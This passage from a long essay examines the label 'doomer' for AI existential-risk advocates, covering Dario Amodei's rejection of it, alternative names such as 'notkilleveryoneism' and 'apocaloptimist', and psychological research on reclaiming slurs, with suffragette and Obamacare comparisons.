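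Mowshowitz also relayed Yudkowsky's answer to the point about a single narrow goal. Theorists talk about an AI that wants only paperclips because it is easier to explain how such a system would weigh its options. An AI that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred other things, would behave the same way, since power would help it get all of them. This answer addresses the number of goals, but not Amodei's suggestion that models might pursue their goals less relentlessly. Mowshowitz expects that complexity to disappear as systems become more capable. He may be right, but this is a prediction from theory, and Amodei distrusts such predictions.

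### Who caused the backlash

Mowshowitz blamed the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests. He also blamed the passage of time, because nobody had died yet and people took that as a sign that the warnings were overblown. He admitted that advocates had made mistakes. At the time, he had called the 2023 open letter for a pause in AI development a mistake and had criticized some proposed regulations for covering systems that were too small. But he thought every important cause had overreached in this way, and that most of the people involved had been remarkably restrained.

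In another footnote, Amodei observes that the public, unlike policymakers, seems to be very concerned about the risks of AI, which is some evidence against his own explanation. If odd language had caused the backlash, it should have put off ordinary people at least as much as officials, whereas lobbying would affect officials first. This evidence isn't decisive, because officials may have heard far more of the odd language, and embarrassing quotations from the other side make a lobbyist's job easier.

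Amodei is surely right that style affects whether people listen. Someone who sounds like a prophet will be treated as one, especially by people who can't check the argument. His critics conceded that his own approach had advantages. Stewart thought the essay's real effect would come from its simplest message, that AI is serious and could end badly. Mowshowitz thought the essay worked well for people who knew only the basics and were willing to listen because Amodei had written it.

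However, restrained language can weaken a warning. Mowshowitz complained that by writing about "autonomy risks" instead of AI takeover, Amodei made his warning easier to ignore for people who didn't want to hear it. Amodei could also have told people to stick to the facts and admit uncertainty without calling anyone religious.

### From refusing the label to calling for a slowdown

Amodei's sober manner and loud refusal of the "doomer" label have not kept him out of the category. In June 2026 critics were accusing him of using predictions of doom as marketing. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) reported Huang's remark that chief executives who made sweeping claims about job losses had a "God complex". Amodei replied that his message was "no doom is coming", but that he was as concerned as ever.

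He returned to the subject in August with a long post on X. Ma (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that he denied having been too negative and said that clips on social media made him sound gloomier than he was. He wrote that people disliked AI because they distrusted companies and governments, and that curing cancer would change their minds but an advertisement promising to cure it wouldn't. In the meantime, he would keep being honest about the risks. He had recently softened his forecast about jobs, as had Sam Altman, while both their companies were preparing to go public.

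On policy he moved the other way. In January he had written that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei and Altman had both called for a slowdown by the end of September. Fourteen months earlier, the description "He wants to slow things down" had infuriated Amodei. This need not be a contradiction, because he had told Kantrowitz what might change his mind. But he was now asking for a milder version of what MIRI wants, and he did not, in any of these reported statements, take back what he had written about doomers.

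The attacks continued. *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) reported Huang's view that there was a "0% chance" of an AI doomsday and that AI leaders who warned of one were irresponsible. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (CBS News, 2026) reported that he also called such predictions unscientific. Amodei uses "doomer" for someone who is certain about the outcome, but Huang was the one claiming certainty in this dispute. At a White House lunch on 29 September, Huang and other technology executives questioned Amodei about his public warnings, and he told them it was important to be honest. That week, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that LeCun had called Amodei "deluded". A few days later, the headline *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to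 AI doomerism* (Hong, 2026) used "doomerism" for concern about existential risk in general, which would include Amodei's.

Refusing the label did not stop the attacks on Amodei, though he might have fared worse if he hadn't refused it. Huang had commercial reasons to oppose him whatever he called himself.

### Other prominent figures

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton don't appear to have publicly refused the label "doomer", although journalists apply it to both. Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that his latest research pointed to a technical solution to the biggest safety risks, and that his optimism had risen "by a big margin". That makes him a poor example of a fatalist, but he was discussing the risks, not the label. He and Hinton also gave interviews for Garrison Lovely's article about "doomers", but this doesn't show that they accept the label, since interviewees rarely choose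 the headline. They may have less to lose from it than Amodei, who has to win over investors and customers.

Yudkowsky is the clearest case of a prominent person who rejects the word altogether. According to Shapira, he and some others at MIRI hate it and see it as a weapon against them. Unlike Amodei, they haven't tried to apply it to anyone else, which would be difficult because hardly anyone is more worried than they are.

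## The names proposed instead

Even if Yudkowsky hates the word "doomer", people who stop using it will need another. The LessWrong commenter who preferred rudeness to inaccuracy thought the advocates, not their critics, were responsible for finding one, since people were bound to talk about such a well-funded movement and would need a name for it. The commenter complained that critics who tried "AI safety" were told the phrase now belonged to other people with a different political programme. If the advocates agreed on a new name and used it themselves, the commenter would happily switch.

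The offer was reasonable, but nobody had the authority to accept it on behalf of Hinton, MIRI and the users of LessWrong. One reader suggested that the only hope was for somebody to launch a catchy name and see whether it went viral. The post against "doomer" preferred descriptions such as "people who assign 80+% to doom", which headline writers will not use because they are too long. It suggested that the length might even be a benefit, because it discourages talking about people instead of evidence.

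A good replacement would be short and accurate. It would exclude people who hold quite different views and be hard for them to take over. Opponents would also have to be willing to use it, which rules out most flattering names. These requirements conflict, because a name that people are glad to have is one that others will want too. "Doomer" does poorly on accuracy but well on most of the other requirements, because it is short, opponents love using it, and nobody else is trying to claim it.

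### How advocates lost two names

*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) gives a longer version of the commenter's account. Landau-Taylor is a critic who sees no reason to expect superintelligence soon, and much of his essay argues that the advocates have sped up the technology they fear. According to him, most of them first called themselves AI safety advocates, but factions with smaller worries, such as misinformation and biased algorithms, took over the name to borrow the authority of a cause that Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton had endorsed. The advocates moved to "AI alignment" rather than fight about it in public, and then lost that name too. Yudkowsky coined "AI notkilleveryoneism" as a name nobody could take, but it failed to catch on. That left "doomer", which Landau-Taylor uses throughout, though he regrets its rudeness.

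He seems to have the order of events right. In a 2021 doctoral thesis, a researcher and longtime member of this community noted that "AI alignment" had recently overtaken "AI safety" and was more specific to existential risk. But the researcher gives a different reason why "AI safety" became so broad, which is that around 2015, people worried about extinction broadened the phrase themselves to cover problems such as self-driving car crashes, because they wanted to look respectable. If so, the advocates widened the name to include other people, rather than having it taken from them, and then complained that it was too broad.

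Yudkowsky's explanation is closer to Landau-Taylor's. He complained that "AI safety" had come to mean "short-term publishable, fundable, 'relatable' topics affiliated with academic-left handwringing". A LessWrong user guessed that he meant Timnit Gebru and her allies, and another replied that people usually call their work AI ethics. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, gives that reply some support. He recalls a November 2022 talk by Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who was spending a year at OpenAI working on safety. Aaronson said that only months earlier he had thought the two terms more or less synonymous, and had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". People rarely take the name of a group they despise, and Aaronson's mistake suggests that outsiders could confuse the two names on their own. Still, racial and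 gender bias were among the main targets of early efforts to make language models safe, so some of the work Yudkowsky disliked probably was called safety.

Landau-Taylor's account is weaker on "alignment", which had never meant only preventing AI from killing everyone. An alignment researcher made this point on LessWrong by citing early definitions. Stuart Russell had used "value alignment" for giving a machine the same values as the human race. MIRI had defined an aligned system as one that "reliably pursues beneficial goals", and Yudkowsky had used the word for almost any research that would help advanced AI turn out well. A company that trains a chatbot to be helpful can claim to be doing all of this in a small way. Another user thought that alignment on LessWrong had usually meant preventing extinction, which is probably true, but people outside the forum don't have to use the word that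 way.

The word "alignment" can even cover work that makes AI more dangerous in the wrong hands. *“AI Alignment” is a Dangerously Overloaded Term*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes replacing it with two words. "Aimability" means getting AI to do what its maker or user intends, good or bad, so an AI that helped its owner start a plague would count as a success. "Goalcraft" means choosing goals that lead to good outcomes. According to the essay, almost all technical work on alignment is about aimability.

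Some of the people who broadened "alignment" must have been insiders. Landau-Taylor himself writes that the advocates built a recruiting pipeline that supplied a substantial fraction of the AI companies' top researchers. Some of those recruits presumably took the word with them to the companies.

### A name nobody would steal

Yudkowsky intended "notkilleveryoneism" for work aimed only at stopping AI from killing everyone, so someone working on a chatbot's manners was unlikely to claim the name. A few people adopted it. In March 2023 MIRI (2023) published a post about a neglected kind of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem", with the old word in brackets, perhaps for readers who didn't know the new one. A LessWrong user wanted to rename the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical research, after some pronounceable version of "AIdontkilleveryoneism". Two years later, a reader of Landau-Taylor's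 essay was still calling for more money for "AI Notkilleveryoneism research". But they all used the word for the research rather than the people, and it is hard to turn into a name for a person.

Yudkowsky's word probably failed less because it was silly than because it gave opponents nothing they could openly oppose. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum, defending silly names in general, pointed to "Brexit" and to "YIMBY" ("yes in my back yard"), the name of a movement for building more homes. But people can say they are against Brexit or more homebuilding without embarrassment, and an opponent who used Yudkowsky's word would seem to be admitting to wanting everyone killed. Even Jensen Huang, who puts the chance of an AI doomsday at zero, presumably agrees that AI shouldn't kill everyone.

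The word is also too specific for some people who might want to use it. One commenter warned people not to use it unless they were confident that a misaligned AI would kill literally everyone. It doesn't fit the views of someone who expects machines to take permanent control but leave a few million people alive, even though that is also an existential risk.

A milder solution is to add a word, as in "AI existential safety". Some researchers do this, but listeners tend to drop the extra word and hear "AI safety" again. Another user feared that even "catastrophic risk" would come to include accidents that kill dozens of people. This user thought any name for extreme risks would be watered down for a while as it became mainstream. If that is right, "notkilleveryoneism" kept its meaning because it was unpopular.

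### Pessimists and preppers

The post against "doomer" suggested "AI pessimist" for someone who thinks a bad outcome quite likely, and "AI concerned" for someone who thinks it possible enough to worry about. The commenter who had demanded a new name called the first "not a terrible candidate", but expected outsiders to take it over as they had taken "AI safety". The name already fits some outsiders. As another commenter pointed out, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender are pessimistic about AI, and they are savagely critical of people who expect it to cause extinction. "AI concerned" is even broader, since it would fit a parent who worries about AI's effect on homework.

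Someone then offered "MIRI-style pessimist", and two other users liked it. It is much more precise, and an opponent could say it without being rude. But it means nothing to anyone who hasn't heard of MIRI, and it leaves out Bengio and most of the others journalists call doomers.

Nevin Freeman, who also looked for an alternative, chose "AI prepper". One LessWrong user was unimpressed. Another thought it a definite improvement on "doomer" but slightly preferred "strategist", which is more dignified and mentions neither AI nor danger. Preppers store food and fuel in case society collapses, so the name recalls the peak-oil doomers and their adapted homes. It also suggests private survival, though stored supplies would not protect anyone from extinction.

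The name was also easy for others to adopt. The AI Prepper, a newsletter, begins its first issue by describing a wave of ominous posts that circulated among technology insiders in February 2026. "Learn to forage," one of them read. This advice is for living through an upheaval, whereas most of the people called doomers want to prevent one.

The same LessWrong discussion produced a decent name for the other side, "AI risk skeptic", which both users preferred to "AI optimist". Critics would probably accept it, because people like to think of themselves as skeptics. The obvious opposite, "believer", would be a poor name for AI risk advocates because critics already accuse them of being religious.

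### Numbers and policies

Rob Bensinger of MIRI proposed sorting people by their p(doom):

- "AGI risk fractionalist" for less than 2%
- "AGI-wary" for about 2% to 20%
- "AGI-alarmed" for about 20% to 80%
- "AGI-grim" for more than 80%

This scale is far more exact than "doomer". Harlan Stewart, at 75%, would be AGI-alarmed even though he works at MIRI, and Huang would be a fractionalist even though he says the fraction is zero. The scale also suits people who change their minds, since a new estimate brings a new name. No outsider would want to take over these names, and an opponent could use them without insulting anybody.

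But the opponent would first have to find out each person's estimate, and many people don't have one. Those who do may mean different things by "doom". Some of the names also seem too mild. "Wary" suggests ordinary caution, and someone who thinks there is a 15% chance of human extinction has reason to feel more than that.

Bensinger suggested separate names for opinions about whether and when people should build AGI, including "AGI eventualist" and "AGI variabilist". Separating the forecast from the policy is the best idea in any of these proposals, because "doomer" combines the two. The names are less good, because a reader can probably work out what an eventualist wants but would need a definition of "variabilist". None of Bensinger's terms caught on. In October 2024, people including Ajeya Cotra and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg discussed on X whether "doomer" was a relevant term.

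Some campaigners have solved the problem by naming themselves after what they want. PauseAI wants to pause AI development, so a reporter can call its members pause campaigners. The phrase is short and accurate, and opponents of a pause have no reason to use it for themselves. Some opponents may still object to it, since Landau-Taylor calls "Pause AI" a euphemism for forcibly halting research. Groups with other goals also need a different name. A reader of his essay objected that most AI policy organisations are working for things such as transparency and safety research, not for a pause.

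### Apocaloptimists

A new name, "apocaloptimist", reached a large audience in 2026 through *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell that premiered at the Sundance festival in January and was on Netflix by September. In it, Roher interviews people who expect AI to bring disaster and others who expect it to bring great benefits. In Toronto Life's interview *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human*, he said that people often describe AI as a technology that will either end the world or save it, and that an apocaloptimist "refuses the binary". Universal Pictures' promotional page for the film, *AI DOC*, has a link to "join the apocaloptimist community".

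"Apocaloptimist" is funny, and it corrects the impression that worried people have given up. But nearly anyone could claim it, including Sam Altman, who has warned of extinction and whose company sells AI. It also starts with the apocalypse, which helps critics who compare AI warnings to religious prophecy. And it describes a mood, which can change. In October Daniel Roher, who directed *The AI Doc* (2026), told Democracy Now! that he was "really scared" and was struggling to compartmentalise what he had learned.

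Critics of the film kept using the word "doomer". Emily Bender had agreed to an interview because she thought Roher was trying to make sense of the debate for his audience. After seeing the film, Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, called it a vehicle for hype "of the doomer-booster variety". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes for Techdirt, listed Yudkowsky, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jeffrey Ladish among the film's "AI doomer figures". Roher, though, had chosen the new name only for himself.

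The film also helped to advertise a second name. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit whose co-founder Tristan Harris appears in the film, uses its page about *The AI Doc* to invite viewers to "Join the Human Movement". The name is easy to remember, but it doesn't mention AI, and the movement's concerns go well beyond extinction. Opponents are also unlikely to use a name that implies they are against humans.

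The Center for Humane Technology wrote in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people could now conveniently see the film. That figure counts people with the right subscriptions and doesn't show that any of them have started calling themselves apocaloptimists.

### One person under each name

Suppose a schoolteacher thinks there is a 15% chance that AI will cause human extinction and wants a treaty banning superintelligence. Each name would give a stranger a different impression of her.

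| Name | What a stranger learns | What the name hides or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doomer | She thinks AI could kill everyone | She sounds as if she has given up, so the treaty makes no sense |
| AI safety advocate | She wants AI to be less dangerous | An AI company's engineer who opposes the treaty could have the same name |
| Supporter of notkilleveryoneism | She is worried about extinction in particular | It gives no hint of how likely she thinks it is, or of the treaty |
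| AI pessimist | She expects AI to turn out badly | She thinks survival is much more likely than extinction |
| AI concerned | Something about AI bothers her | It could be extinction or homework |
| AGI-wary | Her estimate is between about 2% and 20% | She sounds too relaxed to want a worldwide ban |
| AI prepper | She expects trouble | She seems to be stocking her cellar, not lobbying her government |
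| Apocaloptimist | She is frightened but hopeful | Altman could say the same, and he is building what she wants to ban |
| Member of the Human Movement | She wants ordinary people to have a say | Extinction has disappeared, and so has the treaty |
| Pause campaigner | She wants governments to stop something | Her estimate could be 1% or 99%, and a ban may last longer than a pause |

"AGI-wary pause campaigner" would convey most of what matters about her, but no newspaper is going to print it.

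### "AI safety" again

The name "AI safety" has survived, though Landau-Taylor wrote that the advocates had abandoned it. The researcher whose thesis recorded the move to "alignment" now thinks people are again using "AI safety" as shorthand for preventing extinction. Someone recently told this researcher that they only did alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff". The researcher thought the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

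Journalists use the name too. In April The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on the donors of the "AI safety movement", while the movement's opponents talked about doomers in the same article. David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's low opinion of AI. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. In October Democracy Now! introduced Tristan Harris as "a leading AI safety advocate", although he was there to discuss a film with "apocaloptimist" in its title. So critics do have a name that is neither rude nor badly inaccurate, contrary to what the LessWrong commenter found in 2023.

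"AI safety" is still a vague name. According to the same long-standing researcher, the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry have associated it with "wokeness", which makes it easier for them to dismiss worries about extinction along with everything else the term covers. Some people have switched to "AI security" in response.

The term "AI safety" has not replaced "doomer" in headlines. When Jacob Coxon's resignation post went viral in September 2026, Fortune published Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). The headline described a frightening event, and "AI safety moment" would have suggested routine precautions.

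## How reclaiming an insult works

People who can't get rid of an insult can reclaim it by using it themselves, which psychologists also call "reappropriation". Gay activists did this with "queer", and some AI risk advocates have tried it with "doomer". The LessWrong user who argued against "doomer" doubted that reclaiming it would help, because people would still have camps to belong to. But it might make the word less hurtful, and psychologists have been testing whether that happens with other insults.

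### The theory and its first tests

Most of this work starts from a theory that Galinsky, Wang and colleagues (2013) set out in *The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels*. Outsiders use a slur to keep a group in its place. When a member of the group calls himself by the slur, he challenges outsiders' control over the word. Onlookers infer that anyone who dares to do this must have some power, and that his group does too. People tend to respect power, so the word begins to seem less shameful.

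The theory also works in reverse: people are more willing to use the word when they feel that their group is strong. Association for Psychological Science's *How To Defuse a Hateful Slur* gives two examples from American history. In 1964, the year of the Civil Rights Act, the comedian Dick Gregory published an autobiography with a racial slur as its title. The activist group Queer Nation appeared after many states had repealed their sodomy laws.

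Galinsky and his colleagues ran ten experiments, which Paolini (2019) describes in *The Use of Homophobic Labels*. In the first, the researchers asked volunteers to think of an insulting name for a group they belonged to, then remember a time when the group had power or a time when it lacked power. Those who remembered having power were more willing to call themselves by the name. The second experiment compared memories of the group's power with memories of the volunteer's own power, and only memories of the group's power made people more willing. If that holds for "doomer", Dario Amodei would be more willing to call himself one if AI risk advocates as a whole seemed to be winning, but his own influence as a chief executive would not have that effect.

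Other experiments looked at what happens after someone uses the word:

- People who recalled calling themselves by an insulting name reported feeling more powerful at the time than people who recalled somebody else doing it.
- Volunteers read about two boys, Tom and Bill, in a school corridor. They thought Bill had more power if he called himself "queer" than if Tom called him that.
- In a made-up newspaper story about a public meeting, either a Crimean man or his audience used an invented slur for Crimeans. Readers thought Crimeans as a people had more power when the man used it of himself.
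- Volunteers recalled seeing a member of some minority, not their own, either use a slur of himself or hear it from an outsider. They rated the slur as less negative in the first case, and the minority as having more power over it.

The last two experiments tested whether the effect occurs with any name, or only with insults. Self-use improved people's opinion of an insult such as "bitch" but made no difference to a plain description such as "woman".

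These were fairly small experiments. Two of those that relied on memories had an average of 73.5 participants, split between two conditions, according to Bianchi, Carnaghi and colleagues (2024), in *From self to ingroup reclaiming of homophobic epithets*. The effects in those two were of medium size, between 0.52 and 0.65 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's answers vary.)

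Bianchi and his colleagues then repeated the memory experiments with gay men and got larger effects. In their first study, 158 men each recalled a time when they had called themselves a homophobic slur, a gay man had called them one, or a straight man had. They then rated how negative the slur was and how powerful they felt on seven-point scales. In the second study, the researchers asked each of 99 men about all three situations.

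| Who used the slur | Negativity, first study | Power, first study | Negativity, second study | Power, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man himself | 4.33 | 5.19 | 3.58 | 5.55 |
| Another gay man | 3.93 | 4.24 | 4.04 | 4.25 |
| A straight man | 6.25 | 2.92 | 6.30 | 2.46 |

The replication succeeded, and it also found that a slur hurts less when it comes from another member of the group. The reason is less clear, because the men were remembering very different occasions. In the first study, the researchers classed 85% of the memories involving a straight man as plain stigmatisation, compared with 11% of the memories of self-use. More than a third of the self-use memories were jokes, and a man may feel powerful when he is joking with friends, whatever word he uses. Bianchi and colleagues also acknowledge that the men rated power and negativity at the same time, so nobody can tell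 whether feeling powerful made the word seem milder or the other way round.

The second study could include only men who had experienced all three situations, which ruled out 235 of its 340 volunteers. Most men who disliked the idea of using the slur would have been excluded. So the study shows that self-use feels good to people who already do it, which is less helpful to someone deciding whether to start.

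### What onlookers think

Opponents will call an advocate a doomer whether or not the advocate adopts the label. The advocate can say "I'm a doomer," use a neutral name, or deny being a doomer. Studies that compare adopting a label with the other two options have been less encouraging than studies that compare it with being labeled by an opponent.

Sturaro, Suitner and Fasoli (2023), in *When is Self-labeling Seen as Reclaiming?*, showed 407 people in Italy a picture of a man, Marco, at a Pride parade. His sign said either that he was gay or that he was a "frocio", a homophobic slur, and the caption described him as either gay or straight. The slur did not make him seem more powerful than the ordinary word did, though the measure of power was unreliable. Participants also thought the slur did less to support the gay community. Gay and bisexual participants found the slur less offensive when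 Marco was gay. Straight participants made no such distinction, even though they were mostly young and progressive and the setting was a Pride parade.

Klysing, Braun and colleagues (2024) found much the same in *The Use and Perception of Reclaimed Group Labels*, where 276 participants read about a man or woman who used a descriptive, reclaimed or derogatory label for themselves. Using the derogatory label didn't make people seem more powerful. Gay men who used it seemed to have less agency, though no less influence or effectiveness. These results don't contradict the 2013 experiments, because a man who calls himself a slur may well seem more powerful than a man whom someone else is insulting, but no more powerful than a man who just says he is gay.

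Onlookers also have to realise that the speaker is reclaiming the word. *Taming Uncivil Discourse* (Gibson, Epstein and Magarian, 2020) studied this using The Slants, an Asian American rock band that took its name from a slur and went to the US Supreme Court for the right to trademark it. The researchers surveyed about 2,000 non-Asian Americans and 500 East Asian Americans. Half saw a photograph of the real band, and half saw a fictitious band whose members looked European.

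People who saw the real band were more likely than those who saw the white band to think it was reclaiming the slur, but on average they found the name slightly more disparaging. Among those shown the real band, people who saw a reclaiming motive tended to find the name less disparaging. This correlation was stronger for Asian Americans (−0.47) than for everyone else (−0.24). Among the non-Asians who most favoured a hierarchy of groups, the relationship reversed, and those who saw the motive found the name more disparaging.

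A stranger who sees "doomer" in someone's online profile has even less context than a photograph would provide. Without knowing about the dispute over the word, the stranger would probably take it as a sincere description.

Denying the label, as Amodei does, is better for the person but worse for the group. *I am, I am not* (Cheng, Whitson and Wang, 2025) compared people who claimed a slur ("I am X") with people who rejected it ("I am not X"). Kellogg Insight's *To Reclaim a Slur or Reject It?* (2026) describes the paper's seven studies. In one, participants chatted online with a supposed fellow participant, Minji, whose blog title either claimed or rejected a slur for Asians. Those who had seen Minji claim the slur were less willing to let Minji lead a shared task. Across the studies, people found the slur less negative after someone had claimed it, but they liked that person less and were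 less willing to hire or promote them. This backlash came mainly from people who believed most strongly that existing hierarchies were fair.

The 2017 review *Challenge Your Stigma* anticipates part of this result, noting that attempts to escape a stigma can help an individual while leaving the stigma unchanged or even reinforcing it. Amodei's critics made a similar complaint about him. However, he has little reason to accept personal harm to improve the reputation of a label he thinks other people deserve.

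*Challenge Your Stigma* also warned that reclaiming has pitfalls, and more recent experiments suggest a serious one. In *Reclaimed Homophobic Hate Speech Backfires* (2026), Puchała and two colleagues at the University of Warsaw tested whether overhearing a reclaimed slur makes people more tolerant of ordinary abuse. Petrova (2026) describes the method in *Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds*. The researchers told 489 straight Polish adults that they were evaluating audio software. Some heard neutral remarks about gay people, and others heard a slur, supposedly recorded either at a pride parade or at another public gathering. Everyone then heard traditional anti-gay abuse. Compared with those who had heard the neutral remarks, conservatives and moderates who had heard the parade recording found that abuse less offensive and were less accepting of gay people.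 Liberals showed no significant effect.

A second experiment, with 242 conservatives, confirmed that they became desensitised. In a third, 181 gay participants felt worse after hearing the slur, whether or not they thought it came from a parade. Poland is fairly hostile to gay people, so the effects might be weaker elsewhere. "Doomer" is also a much milder word. But an opponent who hears advocates cheerfully call themselves doomers may reasonably conclude that nobody minds the word, and keep using it to dismiss them.

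### Taking the word away from outsiders

In *Reclamation*, the philosopher Mihaela Popa-Wyatt explains reclaiming through the idea of a speech act, something a person does by speaking. Saying "I promise," for example, makes a promise. According to Popa-Wyatt, someone who utters a slur takes a high position in the conversation and gives the target a low one, which often outlasts the conversation.

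Speech acts only work under certain conditions. For example, a stranger can't fire you by saying "you're fired". A slur needs a believable imbalance of power between speaker and target, and the target has to belong to the group in question. When a gay man calls himself queer, the word fails as a slur because he doesn't fit the role of oppressor. If enough people do this, others begin to hear the word as a different speech act, one that gives the speaker a position of strength. Outsiders can't perform this new act, and the old one becomes harder for them to perform.

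Popa-Wyatt thinks one person can't establish an insult's new meaning alone. At a Pride march where everyone is chanting "we're here, we're queer", a bystander who shouts "queers!" has little effect. A gay man who answers a bigot at a party with the marchers' words may also succeed, depending on how the other guests react. She follows Galinsky in describing three stages. Individuals use the word first, then the group adopts it as a rallying symbol, and finally outsiders accept its new meaning.

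She also offers a simple game to show why using the word makes sense. Each side can speak or stay silent, and the numbers stand for power gained or lost.

| | Target uses the word proudly | Target stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent uses it as a slur | Target 0 or +1, opponent 0 or −1 | Target −1, opponent +1 |
| Opponent stays silent | Target +1, opponent −1 | Both 0 |

The target does better by using the word, whatever the opponent does. But these payoffs are assumptions, and they leave out the personal downside that Cheng and her colleagues found, which we can call *c*. If the opponent stays silent, the target now gets 1 − *c* by speaking and 0 by staying silent. If the opponent uses the slur and the two acts cancel out, the target gets −*c* by speaking and −1 by staying silent. In both cases, speaking is better only if *c* is less than 1. A movement might therefore benefit from having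 members who call themselves doomers, while each member would prefer that somebody else did it.

### Naming a group and naming a belief

A gay man who calls himself queer already acknowledges that he is gay. He and the person insulting him disagree only about whether he should be ashamed of it. If reclaiming the word works, it still describes him accurately but no longer implies that he should be ashamed.

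"Doomer" is different because people dispute whether it describes AI risk advocates accurately. It can mean someone who expects extinction or someone who has given up trying to prevent it, and most advocates deny that they have given up. An advocate who cheerfully says "I'm a doomer" may persuade a listener that doomers are brave and funny, but the listener may still think they are fatalists. The listener now has better evidence for that belief, because the advocate has accepted the label. Advocates who use the word for themselves could therefore remove its contempt but make the misunderstanding worse.

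People who adopt the label also can't simply reply that it doesn't describe them. One of Popa-Wyatt's two conditions for a successful slur is that the speaker has correctly identified the target. Harlan Stewart of MIRI can tell Amodei that the description doesn't fit him because he doesn't think doom is inevitable, but someone who has already accepted the name has to explain that they meant a different sort of doomer.

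People may also think that a belief can deserve contempt, whereas an ethnic origin can't. Popa-Wyatt notes that researchers haven't found the reclaiming effect for labels that express seemingly justified contempt, such as "Nazi". Hardly anyone would put doomers in the same category as Nazis, but someone who finds the extinction argument ridiculous would think it fair to mock it. Adopting a label with pride also doesn't make the belief behind it more plausible, as when someone proudly calls himself a flat-earther.

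The line between groups and beliefs is not sharp. Supporters of Donald Trump reclaimed "deplorables", and Popa-Wyatt accepts this as a case of reclaiming even though the group was hardly oppressed in the way gay people have been. A word can also lose its original meaning. "Tory" meant an Irish outlaw before it meant a British conservative, and it no longer implies that someone is an outlaw. But this change took a long time, which many AI risk advocates don't think they have.

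*Challenge Your Stigma* describes another strategy, reframing, which may suit a disputed belief better. People present the trait behind the insult as a strength instead of adopting the insult itself. Women can argue that stereotypically feminine traits such as social intelligence are essential in a negotiator. An advocate could argue, without mentioning the word "doomer", that a responsible person worries about extinction when the heads of AI companies have warned of it. This lets the advocate say exactly what they believe, but it does nothing to stop other people from using the word.

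### Suffragettes

The Daily Mail coined "suffragette" in 1906 to mock the Women's Social and Political Union, Emmeline Pankhurst's militant campaign for votes for British women. The existing word, "suffragist", covered anyone who wanted to extend the vote, and the new ending made the campaigners sound small and silly. They adopted it anyway. They are supposed to have joked that it should be pronounced with a hard "g", because they were going to get the vote. In 1912 they launched a newspaper called The Suffragette.

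The Union reclaimed the word as a group, as Popa-Wyatt recommends. It had members, money and a newspaper, so it could repeat "suffragette" in its own sense until the public got used to it. The word was also easier to adopt than "doomer" is for AI risk advocates. Its first part names what the campaigners wanted, and only the ending was insulting, so they could accept the whole word without conceding anything about their aims. "Doomer" refers to the outcome that AI risk advocates are trying to prevent.

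Moderate campaigners, such as Millicent Fawcett, kept calling themselves suffragists, with good reason, since the suffragettes were breaking windows and setting fire to buildings. If "doomer" followed this pattern, the people campaigning hardest for a halt would adopt it, and people like Yoshua Bengio would keep some other name. The word would become more precise because it would refer to one wing of a movement. But journalists would have to respect the difference, and at present they often call both wings doomers.

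The suffragettes also benefited from winning. Most British women over 30 got the vote in 1918, and women got it on the same terms as men in 1928. It is hard to tell how much of the word's present dignity comes from the campaigners' use of it and how much from nearly everyone now agreeing with them. Advocates of a halt to superintelligence could not count on the same vindication, because if they succeeded, there would be no catastrophe and their critics could say there had never been any danger.

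### Obamacare

Republicans popularised "Obamacare" as a dismissive name for the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that Barack Obama signed in 2010. Obama began to embrace the name in 2011, when he said he had no problem with people saying "Obama cares". In a debate with Mitt Romney in October 2012, he said he liked the term. He was unusually well placed to reclaim it because he was one of the most powerful people in the world and had millions of supporters to repeat it.

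A year later, a CNBC poll asked some Americans about "Obamacare" and others about the "Affordable Care Act". Obamacare drew more opposition (46% to 37%) but also more support (29% to 22%), so net support was nearly the same, at −17 points for the nickname and −15 for the formal name. The main difference was that 30% of people didn't know what the Affordable Care Act was, compared with 12% for Obamacare. The nickname also reminded people of a president about whom most of them already had an opinion.

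A year after Obama publicly accepted the nickname, people still answered differently depending on which name the poll used. The poll didn't compare opinions before and after he adopted the word, so it can't show whether doing so helped. In a Morning Consult poll in early 2017, about a third of Americans still either thought Obamacare and the Affordable Care Act were different or didn't know whether they were.

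If "doomer" followed this example, supporters would become comfortable with the word and opponents would go on using it as an insult. It would be better known than "AI safety advocate" and would provoke stronger feelings, both positive and negative. Some people would dislike doomers but agree that governments should do more to prevent an AI catastrophe, without noticing that doomers were asking for this.

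Even this may be optimistic. "Obamacare" was at least an accurate name, since it was Obama's law and dealt with health care. People could also find out what the law did by buying insurance under it, and it became more popular in 2017, when Congress nearly repealed it. Nobody can try out a doomer's prediction that way, so the word itself will be much of what most people know about doomers.

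## Advocates who call themselves doomers

A few AI risk advocates may call themselves doomers as shorthand among colleagues. Others apply the word to themselves when replying to someone who has just used it as an insult. A very small number have publicly adopted it to describe their beliefs, most notably Liron Shapira, who has built a show around it.

### Shorthand and comebacks

In 2023, a LessWrong user argued against the word "doomer". Another user asked who the post was for, since surely nobody called themselves that. Someone replied that some people did, either to keep Twitter posts short or to reclaim the word, and usually after an opponent had used it first.

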